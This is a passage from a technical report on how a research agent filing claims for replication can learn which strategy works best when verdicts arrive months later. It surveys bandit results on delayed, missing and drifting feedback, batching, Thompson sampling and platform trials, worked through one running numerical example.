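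Delay accounts for the same share of the possible loss however fast the agent works. An agent that chooses at random throughout loses T times the average gap, and delay accounts for *d* times the average gap, so the share is *d*/T. The filing rate cancels out, which leaves 9 months out of 60, or 15%.

If the agent doubles its filing rate to 400 claims a month, it loses more successes to the delay, 576, but that is still 15% of the 3,840 it could lose. The loss from ordinary learning hardly changes, rising from 188 to 202, so learning and delay together account for 20% of the possible loss, down from 25%.

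Extending the project helps too. Over ten years, the same nine-month lag still means 288 fewer successes, but this is only 7.5% of the possible loss. In laboratory biology, where the lag is 45 months, the share over five years is 75%, and even a perfect algorithm could prevent only the remaining quarter of the loss.

### When lags vary

If lags vary at random and are unrelated to the outcome, the bound of Joulani and colleagues still applies, because it depends on the number of outstanding claims. They show that this number seldom rises far above the mean delay. With a mean delay of 1,800 rounds and a horizon of 12,000 rounds, the expected maximum number of outstanding claims is at most about 2,080.

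A few extremely slow replications can raise the mean a great deal, though. Lancewicki and colleagues avoid this problem by using quantiles. Let *d*(q) be the number of rounds within which a fraction q of verdicts arrive, so that *d*(0.5) is the median delay. Apart from constant factors, the regret of successive elimination is at most

the minimum over q of [(regret without delay) / q + *d*(q)].

With q = 0.5, the bound on lost reward is twice the ordinary loss from learning plus the median delay, no matter how late the slower half of the verdicts arrive. This is because the faster half is a fair sample of all the verdicts. An agent that ignored the slower half would need to file about twice as many claims to get the same evidence, but would never wait longer than the median delay. The bound holds for every q at once, so the most favourable value applies without the algorithm having to choose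 q or know the distribution of lags.

Suppose that 90% of the verdicts in the running example take nine months and the other 10% take five years, which raises the mean lag from 9 months to about 14. If we again use the average gap to convert delay into lost successes, a rough estimate of the loss is 188/q + 0.16 × *d*(q). With q = 0.9, this gives 209 + 288 = 497 lost successes, only 21 more than if every verdict took nine months. An estimate based on the mean delay would be about 640.

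The best q can be quite low when lags are long. In the cancer biology project, the lower quartile of the lags was 102 weeks and the median was 181 weeks, though these figures probably overstate the spread. With these lags, the estimate is about 1,700 for q = 0.5 but about 1,500 for q = 0.25, so using the fastest quarter of the verdicts gives a better guarantee than using the fastest half.

### When some verdicts never arrive

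A verdict that never arrives has an infinite delay, so the bound based on outstanding claims fails. If 74% of replications never finish, outstanding claims increase by 148 a month and reach 8,880 by the end of the project. The quantile bound still works, because q can be any fraction up to the proportion of verdicts that arrive. In the simplest case, which Lancewicki and colleagues call packet loss, each verdict arrives at once with probability p and otherwise never. Regret is on the order of the no-delay regret divided by p, because the agent needs as many verdicts as before and has to file 1/p times as many claims to get them.

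This result requires that a verdict be equally likely to arrive whether it is a success or a failure. The next table applies the result to the running example, where the verdicts that do arrive take nine months.

| Share of verdicts that arrive | Loss from learning | Loss including delay | Share of possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 188 | 476 | 25% |
| 83% (SCORE, of replications started) | 226 | 514 | 27% |
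| 66% (cancer biology, of experiments started) | 285 | 573 | 30% |
| 50% (a random half of claims checked) | 376 | 664 | 35% |
| 26% (cancer biology, of experiments planned) | 723 | 1,011 | 53% |

When 26% of replications finish, the agent loses about twice as much as it would if all of them did, but it still does much better than choosing at random. If the lag were also 45 months, as in cancer biology, the estimate would exceed 1,920, and the verdicts would come too late to be of much use within five years.

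Only the row where an operator picks half of the claims at random for checking is sure to meet the condition on missing verdicts, because a random choice is unrelated to the outcome. The 26% may not meet it, since Errington and colleagues warn that some failures to finish may count against the original claim.

*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* reports that the 50 completed experiments tested 158 effects that could be compared with the original results. Scoring each effect separately would roughly triple the number of verdicts without tripling the information, because verdicts from the same cells or animals are not independent.

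Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues (2024) confirm in *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome* that an agent can discard missing verdicts if they go missing completely at random. In their bounds, regret increases by a factor of 1/√p rather than 1/p, or about 2 instead of 3.8 when 26% of verdicts arrive. The factor 1/p applies to a fixed gap between success rates, such as 0.2, while 1/√p applies to the worst possible gap, which is just too small to detect in time. With a quarter of the verdicts, that gap is about twice as wide, so the worst-case regret is about twice as large.

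Completion rates can also differ between strategies, and rotating evenly then wastes claims. If the best strategy's claims are the hardest to check, the agent keeps filing inferior claims while it waits for enough verdicts on the best ones. Lancewicki and colleagues propose a phased version of successive elimination, which pauses a strategy once it has enough verdicts for the current phase and continues with the others. When the best strategy is the slow one, the extra claims add no loss because they use that strategy. In a simulation where all of the other strategies' verdicts arrived but only 10% of the best strategy's did, the phased version lost less than the ordinary one.

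The problem is more serious when the chance that a replication is finished depends on the type of claim. Suppose half of strategy A's claims are about surveys, of which 80% would replicate, and half are about animal experiments, of which 40% would. Its true success rate is 60%. If replicators finish 90% of the survey replications but only 10% of the animal ones, then 76% of the verdicts that arrive are successes. Strategy B, with a true rate of 70% and replications that are all equally likely to be finished, would look worse than A no matter how many verdicts the agent collected.

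Mahrooghi and colleagues prove that any algorithm that ignores a variable of this kind can have regret that grows in proportion to the number of claims. The agent can correct for the variable by calculating the success rate for each type separately and weighting each rate by that type's share of the claims filed, which gives the correct 60% for strategy A. This works if, within each type, whether a replication is completed is unrelated to its outcome. The agent still has to wait for enough verdicts on the type that replicators rarely finish, and that type accounts for most of the extra regret in Mahrooghi and colleagues' bound.

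## How much more does a lag cost if success rates change?

If success rates can change arbitrarily, the nine-month lag in the running example can make the agent lose thousands of successes instead of about 288, and the loss keeps growing for as long as the project runs. When rates are fixed, the agent chooses blindly only once, before its first verdicts arrive, but when they change it may have to do so again and again, because each verdict shows how well a strategy worked nine months ago. Gradual change causes a much smaller loss than this worst case, but it limits how accurate the agent's estimates can be, however many claims the agent files.

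### A worst case with nine-month blocks

Suppose that every nine months, a coin toss for each of the five strategies decides whether all or none of its claims will replicate until the next toss. The first verdicts on claims filed after a toss arrive nine months later, just as the next toss makes them useless. The agent therefore succeeds on half of its claims on average, whatever algorithm it uses.

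The best single strategy does better than the agent by luck. Five years contain six full blocks and one of six months, and the luckiest of the five strategies succeeds for 43.2 of the 60 months on average. The agent's expected regret is therefore 13.2 months of claims, or about 2,640 successes, and any algorithm has at least that much regret on at least one set of tosses. With immediate verdicts, the agent would usually find a working strategy within a few claims of each toss, and would do better than any one strategy used throughout.

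Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016), in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, prove a general lower bound with blocks of this kind. They hold each strategy's reward constant for *d* + 1 rounds at a time. The problem is then at least as hard as one in which the agent makes a single choice per block, worth *d* + 1 claims, and afterwards sees how every strategy did. Regret in that simpler problem grows with the square root of the number of blocks, T/(*d* + 1), so the total is on the order of

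(*d* + 1) × √(T/(*d* + 1)) = √((*d* + 1)T).

### Separate learners that take turns

An agent can guarantee a limited loss by running *d* + 1 separate copies of an ordinary algorithm, which take turns to choose. In the running example there would be 1,801 copies. The first would choose the strategy for claim 1 and then for claim 1,802, by which time its first verdict has arrived. No copy ever experiences a delay. If the algorithm's regret over n rounds without delay is at most f(n), the total is at most

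(*d* + 1) × f(T/(*d* + 1)).

Weinberger and Ordentlich introduced this construction in 2002. They proved it is the best possible in the full-information setting, where the agent eventually learns how every strategy would have done, not just the one it used.

Joulani and colleagues extended the construction to bandits and to varying delays. In their version, called BOLD (Black-box Online Learning under Delayed feedback), a copy is busy until its verdict arrives. The agent gives each choice to a free copy and creates a new one if all are busy, so it needs one more copy than the largest number of claims ever outstanding. If delays do not depend on the agent's choices and G is the expected value of that largest number, expected regret is at most (G + 1) × f(T/(G + 1)).

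For a bandit algorithm with f(n) = √(Kn), constants aside, this comes to √((*d* + 1)KT). The delay multiplies the regret by √(*d* + 1), about 42 in the running example, which raises it from 245 to about 10,400. The regret grows because each copy makes only six or seven choices in five years and ignores the verdicts on the other copies' choices, so it can barely try each strategy once. When success rates are fixed, the agent can avoid this waste by treating all verdicts on a strategy as interchangeable, but it can't do that if the rates may have changed in the meantime.

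### One learner that uses every verdict

Joulani and colleagues did not know whether BOLD's bound was the best possible for bandits. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that it is not. They ran a single copy of Exp3 and updated it whenever a verdict arrived. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is on the order of

√((K + *d*)T),

and no algorithm can improve on that rate, because the block argument gives the part with *d* and the ordinary bandit lower bound gives the part with K. In the running example, the rate is about 4,650, against about 245 without delay.

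Exp3 manages this by changing its probabilities in small steps. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that with small enough steps, the probability of choosing any strategy grows by a factor of at most 1 + 1/*d* per round, and so by less than 2.72 over a whole delay. When a verdict arrives, the agent's current probabilities still resemble those with which it chose the claim. But small steps also make it slow to learn. Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin (2019), in *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays*, express both costs in one bound. If η is the step size and D is the sum of all the delays, regret is at most

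ln K / η + η × (1.36 KT + D),

provided the step size is no more than about 0.09 divided by the longest delay. The first term is the cost of learning slowly, and the second is the cost of acting on noisy and outdated evidence. Choosing η to balance them gives a total on the order of √((KT + D) ln K).

The same trade-off appears outside bandits. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) studies agents that choose a point in a continuous space. It splits regret into the regret of learning without delay and a term for how far the agent's choice moves while feedback is delayed.

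The figure of 4,650 leaves out constants and logarithms. With them, the bound in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2019) is about 17,000, which is more than the number of claims. Simple arguments give a useful range for the best achievable guarantee. The coin-toss example shows that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below 2,640. Choosing at random guarantees a regret of at most 9,600, which it reaches when one strategy always succeeds and the others never do.

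### Skipping very late verdicts

When delays vary, Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm has regret on the order of √(KT) + √(D ln K), where D is the total delay. A few extremely late verdicts can make D very large, so Thune and colleagues ignore any verdict whose delay exceeds a threshold. Ignoring a verdict adds at most one lost success to the regret bound and removes that verdict's delay from D.

In an example adapted from theirs, the verdicts on the first 193 claims arrive only at the end of the project and all the others arrive immediately. The late verdicts alone raise D to about 2.3 million and the regret bound to about 2,170. If the agent skips them, the bound is 193 + 245, or about 440.

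Skipping is less useful when slow replications are common. Suppose 10% of verdicts take five years and the rest take nine months, with the five-year delays counted only up to the end of the project. Without logarithms, the delay term is about 5,160 if the agent keeps all the verdicts and about 5,610 if it skips the slow ones, because it could lose 1,200 successes by skipping 1,200 claims. If success rates were fixed, the agent could set the slow tenth aside and lose only about 21 more successes than if every verdict took nine months.

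To choose a threshold, Thune and colleagues' agent has to know either the total delay in advance or each claim's delay when it files the claim. They suggest that a laboratory could supply individual delays from its processing times and order backlog. A replication service could do the same. Zimmert and Seldin's agent needs neither, because it sets its step size from a running total of outstanding claims, which it can always count. Once a claim has been outstanding long enough, the agent stops including it in the total but still learns from its verdict if one arrives.

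### Why filing faster does not help

Dividing the delay term √(*d*T) by the number of claims gives the loss per claim, √(*d*/T). Both *d* and T are proportional to the filing rate, so it cancels, and the loss per claim is

√(lag / length of project) = √(9/60) ≈ 0.39.

The table compares this term with the cost of delay under fixed success rates.

| Change to the running example | Fixed rates | Arbitrary change | Arbitrary change, per claim |
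|---|---|---|---|
| None | 288 | 4,650 | 0.39 |
| Twice as many claims a month | 576 | 9,300 | 0.39 |
| Ten years instead of five | 288 | 6,570 | 0.27 |
| Lag of 4.5 months | 144 | 3,290 | 0.27 |

The two columns of totals measure slightly different things, because the fixed-rate figures assume a gap of 0.2 and the others allow rates anywhere between 0 and 1. If rates are fixed, extending the project from five years to ten does not increase the number of successes lost to delay. If rates can change arbitrarily, the extension adds about 1,900 lost successes, and the agent would need a project four times as long to halve its loss per claim.

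### Gradual drift

Success rates that drift slowly, say by one percentage point a month, are probably more realistic than rates that stay fixed or flip every nine months. The agent in the running example could estimate each strategy's current rate by averaging its most recent verdicts. If it spreads its claims evenly, it receives 40 verdicts a month on each strategy.

With a six-month window, the claims behind those verdicts are between 9 and 15 months old, or 12 months on average. If the rate has drifted steadily in one direction, the estimate is off by 12 points. The sampling error from 240 verdicts is only about 3 points. The next table shows the errors for other windows, in percentage points.

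| Window | Error from age | Sampling error | Combined | Combined, with ten times as many claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.5 | 7.7 | 12.3 | 9.8 |
| 3 months | 10.5 | 4.5 | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| 6 months | 12.0 | 3.2 | 12.4 | 12.0 |

Three months is the best of these windows, but the choice makes little difference. Filing ten times as many claims reduces the smallest error only from 11.4 to 9.8 points, and no number of claims could bring it below 9. Without the lag, a six-month window would give a combined error of about 4.4 points.

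An error of this size does not always lead to a bad choice. If replicators tighten their standards and every strategy's rate falls by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. The agent loses successes when drift causes one strategy to overtake another. Suppose the best strategy falls by a point a month while the others stay at 40%. It drops below them after 20 months, but an agent with a six-month window detects the change about 12 months later. By then the gap is 12 points, and the agent has filed 2,400 claims at an average disadvantage of 6 points, losing about 144 successes. This loss grows with the square of the detection time, so halving that time would reduce it to 36.

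Theorists usually measure performance under drift by dynamic regret, which compares the agent with the best strategy at each moment rather than the best single strategy overall. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) proves a lower bound on dynamic regret when strategies are described by features and feedback is not delayed. The proof divides time into blocks and gives each block new success rates, which are too close together for the agent to tell apart before the block ends. For a given total amount of change V, dynamic regret over T claims must grow at least as fast as V to the power of 1/3 times T to the power of 2/3. Loss per claim therefore falls as the agent files faster, but a lag removes this advantage.

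Li and Li (2025), in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, add a limit on feedback. If the agent can obtain only B verdicts, their algorithm has dynamic regret on the order of

T × (KV/B)^(1/3),

and it does not need to know V in advance. A drift of one point a month for five years makes V = 0.6, which gives about 760 with a verdict on every claim and 950 with verdicts on half. Fewer verdicts do less damage here than under fixed rates, where halving their number doubles the loss from learning. Li and Li's verdicts arrive immediately, however. Wan, Yao and Song (2023), in *Non-stationary Delayed Online Convex Optimization*, combine change with delay for agents that choose from a continuous space. If the agent sees the slope of its reward function after an average delay of *d*, their bound is on the order of √(*d*T(P + 1)), where P measures how far the best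 choice moves over time. Delay and change multiply each other under the square root, so doubling either P + 1 or *d* has the same effect.

An AI agent could improve considerably during one lag. The evaluation group METR reports that the abilities of AI models relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). One of METR's measures is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. If the time horizon doubled every four months, for example, it would double 2.25 times in a nine-month lag. An agent that always used the latest model could then handle tasks nearly five times as long when a verdict arrived as when it filed the claim. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed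 METR's data and found that the estimated doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried, although the time horizons themselves were less certain.

These measurements come largely from software tasks and do not show how replication rates change. They do suggest that one point a month could be too low. If a strategy fails because the model makes coding errors in long experiments, a newer model may use it successfully while the verdicts on the old model's claims are still arriving. (Learning from claims made by the agent's own earlier versions raises further problems, which a later section covers.)

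### Algorithms that handle both settings

An agent cannot know in advance whether its success rates will stay fixed. If it assumes they will, it may drop a strategy that later becomes the best. If it guards against any possible change, it learns more slowly than it needs to when the rates do stay fixed. A best-of-both-worlds algorithm has a guarantee close to the best possible in each setting, without requiring advance information about which one applies.

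Masoudian, Zimmert and Seldin (2022) retuned Zimmert and Seldin's adversarial algorithm in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*. They kept its adversarial guarantee for fixed delays, but the delay term under fixed success rates was still large. That term includes the sum of *d* / (Δ(*a*) ln K) over the inferior strategies, which is about 22,000 in the running example.

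*Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* takes the opposite approach. Its algorithm begins as successive elimination and watches for signs of change:

1. The agent divides most of its claims equally among the strategies still in contention. It drops a strategy only when the observed gap is several margins wide.
2. It goes on filing occasional claims with dropped strategies, since otherwise it could never discover that one had improved.
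3. Whenever verdicts arrive, it checks whether the success rates of the remaining strategies are consistent with their earlier confidence intervals. It also checks whether its total loss is larger than fixed rates could plausibly explain.
4. If a dropped strategy performs as expected for long enough, the agent halves the frequency with which it tries it. If the strategy does much better than before, the agent doubles the frequency, up to its starting level.
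5. If either check in step 3 fails, or a dropped strategy does surprisingly well too many times, the agent switches permanently to an adversarial algorithm such as Zimmert and Seldin's.

Delay complicates step 4 because a verdict may arrive after the agent has changed how often it tries the strategy. The agent stores these late verdicts and uses them if it returns to the frequency it was using when it filed the claims.

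With fixed success rates, the delay term is again about 288 in the running example. With arbitrary change, regret is on the order of √(KT ln T) + √D, which also matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. But the constants are too large for a project of 12,000 claims. The check on total loss in step 3 fails only if the estimated loss exceeds 272 × √(KT ln T) plus a delay term, a threshold of more than 200,000 successes. The agent could never reach it, so its developers would have to set a much lower threshold and give up the formal guarantee. Retesting dropped strategies would still be useful.

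### Claims described by features

An agent often knows something about a possible claim before it chooses a strategy, such as the field or whether an independent dataset exists. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees these features at the start of each round and uses them to choose. *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Levy, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem when feedback is delayed and the features may change arbitrarily from claim to claim.

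In the simpler version, the agent has a list of N rules, each of which assigns a strategy to every combination of features. Levy and colleagues prove that regret against the best rule is on the order of √(KT ln N) + √(D ln N). No algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. The bound grows slowly with the number of rules, roughly doubling when the list goes from 5 rules to 1,000.

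Computing with a long list of rules is slow, so the agent might instead train a model to predict from a claim's features whether it will replicate. Levy and colleagues construct a case in which such a predictor makes no errors when feedback is immediate, but with a delay of one round, the agent's regret grows in proportion to the number of claims. They avoid this by requiring a stable predictor, meaning one whose predictions change little in total as new verdicts arrive. Their guarantee also requires verdicts to arrive in the order the agent filed the claims. Even then, the delay term in the guarantee is larger than their lower bound by a factor of the square root of the longest delay, which is about 42 in the running example.

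Unpredictable delays do much less harm when success rates stay fixed. Schlisselberg and colleagues study this case in a linear bandit, letting an adversary choose the delays separately for each strategy. Their agent files a planned number of claims with each surviving strategy, then files more only where verdicts are missing. As with random delays, the delay term does not grow with the number of features. Apart from logarithms, it is on the order of the largest number of claims outstanding at once.

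### Is the adversarial model too pessimistic?

The worst case is too extreme for most research strategies because it requires success rates that swing between 0% and 100% in step with the lag. If the coin tosses moved each strategy's rate between 40% and 60% instead, the expected regret would fall from 2,640 to 528. Even that would be harsher than gradual drift, because each block is independent of the last, so old verdicts have no predictive value.

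In other respects, real problems can be harder than the model assumes. Thune and colleagues, like Zimmert and Seldin, assume that rewards and delays are set before the agent starts. Their guarantees don't cover a strategy whose success rate falls because the agent has used up the easy claims, since that fall depends on the agent's own choices. The usual benchmark is the best single strategy, and an agent can match it and still do badly when the best strategy changes several times.

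An advantage of the adversarial setting is that its guarantees hold even when verdicts are not independent, as when claims share a faulty dataset.

For planning, counting the likely changes is probably more useful than using the worst-case bound. In the running example, the agent loses 288 successes during the initial blind period and about 144 during a gradual crossing like the one above. It loses at least 360 if the best strategy and an inferior one suddenly swap places, because it files 1,800 claims with a success rate 0.2 below the best available before the first verdict that could reveal the swap.

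## How many rounds of verdicts are enough, and what should the agent do while it waits?

If success rates stay fixed, an agent does almost as well with five well-timed revisions to its choices as with thousands. A nine-month lag allows six revisions in a five-year project, but the first comes too late. The agent should make it after a few hundred claims at most, yet it files 1,800 before any verdict arrives. It can reduce the resulting losses by spreading those claims across its strategies and, in some cases, by filing fewer of them.

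### Six revisions in five years

From month 9 the agent can change its choices with every new verdict, but each verdict is about a claim it filed nine months earlier. A claim filed in month 9 can draw on the first verdicts. A claim filed in month 18 can draw on the verdicts on the agent's month-9 choices, and so on at months 27, 36, 45 and 54. The agent can do no better than one that files in nine-month batches and receives all of a batch's verdicts as soon as the batch ends, because the batching agent always has at least as much information.

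Theorists call this easier problem a batched bandit: the agent commits to its choices for a whole batch before it sees any of the batch's results. Clinical trials work this way, since doctors treat patients in groups. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, analyse a simple policy for two strategies:

1. In every batch but the last, the agent divides its claims equally between the strategies.
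2. After each batch, it checks whether one strategy's confidence interval lies wholly above the other's. If so, it uses the better strategy from then on.
3. If it has not decided by the last batch, it uses the strategy with the higher observed success rate. Exploring in the last batch would be pointless, as the agent could never use the results.

With M batches of the right sizes, the largest regret that any gap can cause is on the order of

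T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))),

apart from logarithms. Perchet and colleagues prove that no policy with M batches can improve on this rate. The table gives its value for 12,000 claims, without constants.

| Batches (M) | Exponent | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 524 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 214 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 150 |
| 6 | 32/63 | 118 |
| 12,000 (a verdict after every claim) | about 1/2 | 110 |

With two batches, regret is 4.8 times the ideal √T. A third batch reduces that factor to 2.0 and a fourth to 1.4. Each extra batch reduces the factor to roughly its square root, so the number of batches needed grows only as log log T. The threshold in Perchet and colleagues' theorem, the base-2 logarithm of ln T, is 3.2 for 12,000 claims and only 4.8 for a trillion.

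*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) uses a batched form of successive elimination to extend the result to any number of strategies, K. Regret increases by a factor of √K. For five strategies, this gives a regret of about 264 with six batches, compared with 245 with immediate verdicts. The paper also shows that an agent gains almost nothing by choosing each batch's size based on earlier results.

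Simulations support the theory. Perchet and colleagues compared their policy with UCB2, a variant of UCB that changes strategies rarely, when the gap was 0.1. UCB2 usually did better across their simulations, but with normally distributed rewards and 10,000 to 40,000 rounds, their policy had lower regret with five batches than UCB2 did with about 50.

### Why the first batch is too long

The right size for each batch depends on how small a gap between the strategies the agent can detect, which is about 1/√t after *t* claims. If it still cannot tell the strategies apart, the gap is probably smaller than that, so each claim in the next batch loses at most about 1/√t. Gao and colleagues therefore end the next batch at claim *a*√t, which limits the batch's total loss to about *a*. They choose *a* so that the last batch ends at *T*.

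For six batches and 12,000 claims, *a* is 118, so the agent should revise its choices after about 118, 1,282, 4,226, 7,673 and 10,338 claims. At 200 claims a month, the first batch would take less than three weeks. Because of the lag, it takes nine months and includes 1,800 claims, about 15 times as many as it should.

An agent with two strategies loses, on average, half the gap between their success rates (Δ) on each blind claim, for a total of 900 × Δ successes. That is 9 successes if the gap is 0.01 and 180 if it is 0.2. If one strategy always succeeds and the other never does, the loss is 900, eight times the worst case with immediate verdicts. With a long lag, the agent loses the most when the gap is large, because it must wait for the few verdicts that would reveal it, whereas with immediate verdicts it loses the most when the gap is just too small to detect in time.

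Perchet and colleagues find the same weakness in batches of equal length, which add regret on the order of TΔ/M. For nine-month batches, T/M is the delay, 1,800, so the added regret is on the order of the delay times the gap Δ, as in the theorems on delayed feedback.

None of this holds if success rates can change arbitrarily. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2020) proves that regret is then at least on the order of T/B, where B is the number of batches. Ignoring constants, an agent with five strategies would need about 49 batches, and so a lag of about five weeks, to match the rate for immediate verdicts. If the agent fixes its batch sizes in advance, the best rate is √(T(K + T/B)), up to logarithmic factors, where K is the number of strategies. With nine-month batches, this gives a regret of about 4,650, the same as for the delayed version of Exp3.

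### Three batches for strategies with features

An agent that describes its strategies by features needs even fewer batches in the long run. Ren, Jin and Xu (2024) prove in *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* that three batches are enough to reach the lowest possible regret as T goes to infinity, and that no algorithm can reach it with fewer on average. Their algorithm uses the first batch to make rough estimates of all the gaps. From these it works out how many claims each strategy needs, and it files those claims in the second batch. If the results are clear enough, it devotes the third batch to the best strategy. Otherwise it eliminates strategies in further batches.

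The 288 successes lost in the blind period become negligible only in the long run, because that loss is fixed while the regret from learning grows with ln T. In the running example, the learning regret is about 20 × ln T, so it would take more than 10^62 claims to reach ten times the blind loss. For the worst case over a finite project, Ren and colleagues still require on the order of log log T batches.

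An agent that gets its verdicts in only a few batches also does worse if it doesn't know how hard the problem is. Suppose the better of two strategies depends on a claim's features. The problem is easy if one strategy is usually well ahead and hard if the two are often nearly tied. With immediate verdicts, an agent can adapt to the difficulty without extra regret. Jiang and Ma (2025) show in *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* that with a fixed number of batches, its regret is larger than that of an agent that knows the difficulty, by a factor that grows as a power of T.

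For a single feature and success rates that vary smoothly with it, their lower bound on that power implies that the factor for 12,000 claims is at least about 9.5 with two batches, 2.6 with three and 1.2 with six, ignoring constants and logarithms. The penalty disappears once the number of batches exceeds the order of log log T. Six revisions are therefore close to enough for this purpose too.

### Spreading claims or choosing at random

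During the first nine months, successive elimination and Thompson sampling lose the same amount on average. They differ once verdicts arrive, because Thompson sampling starts to shift its choices at the first verdict, while successive elimination waits until it can drop a strategy.

Wu and Wager use the standard version of Thompson sampling for rewards of 0 and 1. The agent starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely for each strategy. For every claim, it draws a rate for each strategy from its current beliefs and picks the strategy with the highest draw. Claims still awaiting verdicts don't affect its beliefs. With five strategies, each has a 20% chance of selection at first. One success raises a strategy's chance to 33%, and one failure lowers it to 7%. Chance results in the early verdicts therefore change which strategy it picks for some claims but not all, whereas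 UCB can repeat one strategy for a whole lag.

Other simulations by Wu and Wager suggest that the method works under many patterns of delay. In one, three strategies had success rates of 50%, 40% and 30%, with random delays averaging about 100 rounds. Thompson sampling lost much less than a version of UCB that was given the distribution of delays. In another, verdicts on the best strategy arrived only about 11% of the time, and Thompson sampling did slightly better than ordinary delayed UCB.

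Wu and Wager's bound for Thompson sampling is weaker than the bound for successive elimination when there are many strategies. They do not know whether Thompson sampling does worse in that case or their proof is too loose. They also point to Qin and Russo's modified version of Thompson sampling, which is guaranteed to choose a final strategy not much worse than a uniform experiment would, even if delays are arbitrary and success rates change.

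### Provisional updates

Some strategies differ in settings the agent can vary continuously, such as the sample size or the strength of evidence it requires before filing. Bayesian optimisation searches for good settings when each test takes a lot of time or resources. It usually models the success rate as a Gaussian process, a smooth random curve for which the agent can calculate an estimate and an uncertainty at every setting.

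*Parallelizing Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2012) treats parallel experiments and delayed results as one problem, since in both cases the agent must choose new tests before it knows how earlier ones turned out. A common solution uses placeholder results, as *On Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2019) explains:

1. For each outstanding claim, the agent enters its current estimate as though it were the verdict.
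2. The estimates stay the same, because each placeholder agrees with them exactly. The uncertainty shrinks, because in a Gaussian process it depends on where the agent has tested and not on what it found.
3. A UCB rule adds a margin proportional to the uncertainty. Settings with many outstanding claims now have smaller margins, so the agent tries others.
4. When a real verdict arrives, it replaces the placeholder.

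An agent with separate strategies could use the same method. Suppose it believes that a strategy's success rate is within about 10 percentage points of its estimate. Even before any verdicts arrive, the provisional uncertainty falls to 5 points after the agent has filed 72 claims with that strategy, and to 2.5 points after 360.

Placeholders can make the agent overconfident, because they add no evidence and the real error may still be 10 points. The agent must therefore widen its margins, in this example by a factor of four. This is why delay multiplied the regret in earlier theorems unless the agent began by testing wherever it was least certain. Takeno and Iwazaki (2026), in *Improved Regret Analysis for Parallel Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, report that this opening phase often works badly in practice.

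They avoid both problems with a form of Thompson sampling. The agent draws a random curve from the model and tests its highest point, so successive tests differ without placeholders. Earlier analysis of this method had a bound that grew with √(QT), where Q is the number of outstanding tests. Takeno and Iwazaki prove that for very smooth curves, regret is on the order of

Q × (ln Q)^(k+1) + √(T × (ln T)^(2k+3)),

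where k is the number of settings. The delay therefore adds to regret for this method as well. With one setting and 1,800 outstanding claims, the first term is about 101,000, so the bound is no use for a project of 12,000 claims.

The theorem also assumes a fixed delay. Verma, Dai and Low (2022), in *Bayesian Optimization under Stochastic Delayed Feedback*, prove that the average loss per test still tends to zero when delays are random.

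### Filing fewer claims

An agent that files claims more slowly still waits nine months for its first verdict, but it files fewer claims blind in the meantime. At 100 claims a month, it files 900 instead of 1,800 and loses 144 successes instead of 288.

The important quantity is the number of claims still awaiting verdicts when the agent settles on a strategy. The next table compares four plans for the running example. As in the earlier calculation for successive elimination, observed rates match the true ones, and the agent drops the four inferior strategies once it has 200 verdicts on each of the five.

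| Filing plan | Settles in month | Claims filed by then | Successes lost | Successes in 60 months | Successes per 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 a month throughout | 14 | 2,800 | 448 | 6,752 | 56.3 |
| 100 a month throughout | 19 | 1,900 | 304 | 3,296 | 54.9 |
| 100 a month until the first verdict, then 200 | 18.5 | 2,800 | 448 | 6,212 | 56.0 |
| 200 a month for five months, pause until month 14, then 200 | 14 | 1,000 | 160 | 5,960 | 58.4 |

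Starting slowly and speeding up at the first verdict gains nothing, because the agent settles later and again has 1,800 claims outstanding when it does. It does better if it files the 1,000 claims it needs for learning as fast as possible, then stops until their verdicts arrive.

Even so, the agent that never pauses has the most successes after 60 months, because a blind claim still has a 44% chance of replicating. An agent that pauses gives up 1,800 such claims, or 792 successes. Pausing is worthwhile only if replicating a claim costs more than 0.44 times the value of a success, counting any harm done by false claims, or if the number of replications is limited and time is not. With funding for exactly 12,000 replications, the agent that pauses gets 7,040 successes instead of 6,752, but finishes nine months later.

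Perchet and colleagues give a medical example of this kind. In a trial that measures outcomes six months after treatment, three batches would take 1.5 years. UCB2 could use as many as 56 batches, which would take 28 years. These times assume that the researchers treat nobody while they wait for outcomes, so they can make each batch any size.

Researchers who run platform trials, which test a changing set of treatments against a shared control group, face the same decision about whether to pause recruitment. In *Evaluating Efficiency of Platform Trials Under Delayed Outcomes Using Treatment Throughput*, Mukherjee and Wason (2026) count how many treatments these trials can evaluate per 1,000 participants. If a trial recruits 10 people a month for three treatments and a control, a six-month delay adds 45 participants to the treatment groups before the first results are complete. If a treatment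 then proves ineffective, the extra participants who received it contributed nothing to that finding.

In their simulations, efficiency falls markedly once the delay exceeds two thirds of the time needed to recruit for one treatment. The research agent needs five months to file 200 claims with each strategy, so by this rule a lag of more than about three months would make it much less efficient. The rule comes from trials with particular stopping rules, so it is only a rough guide for an agent.

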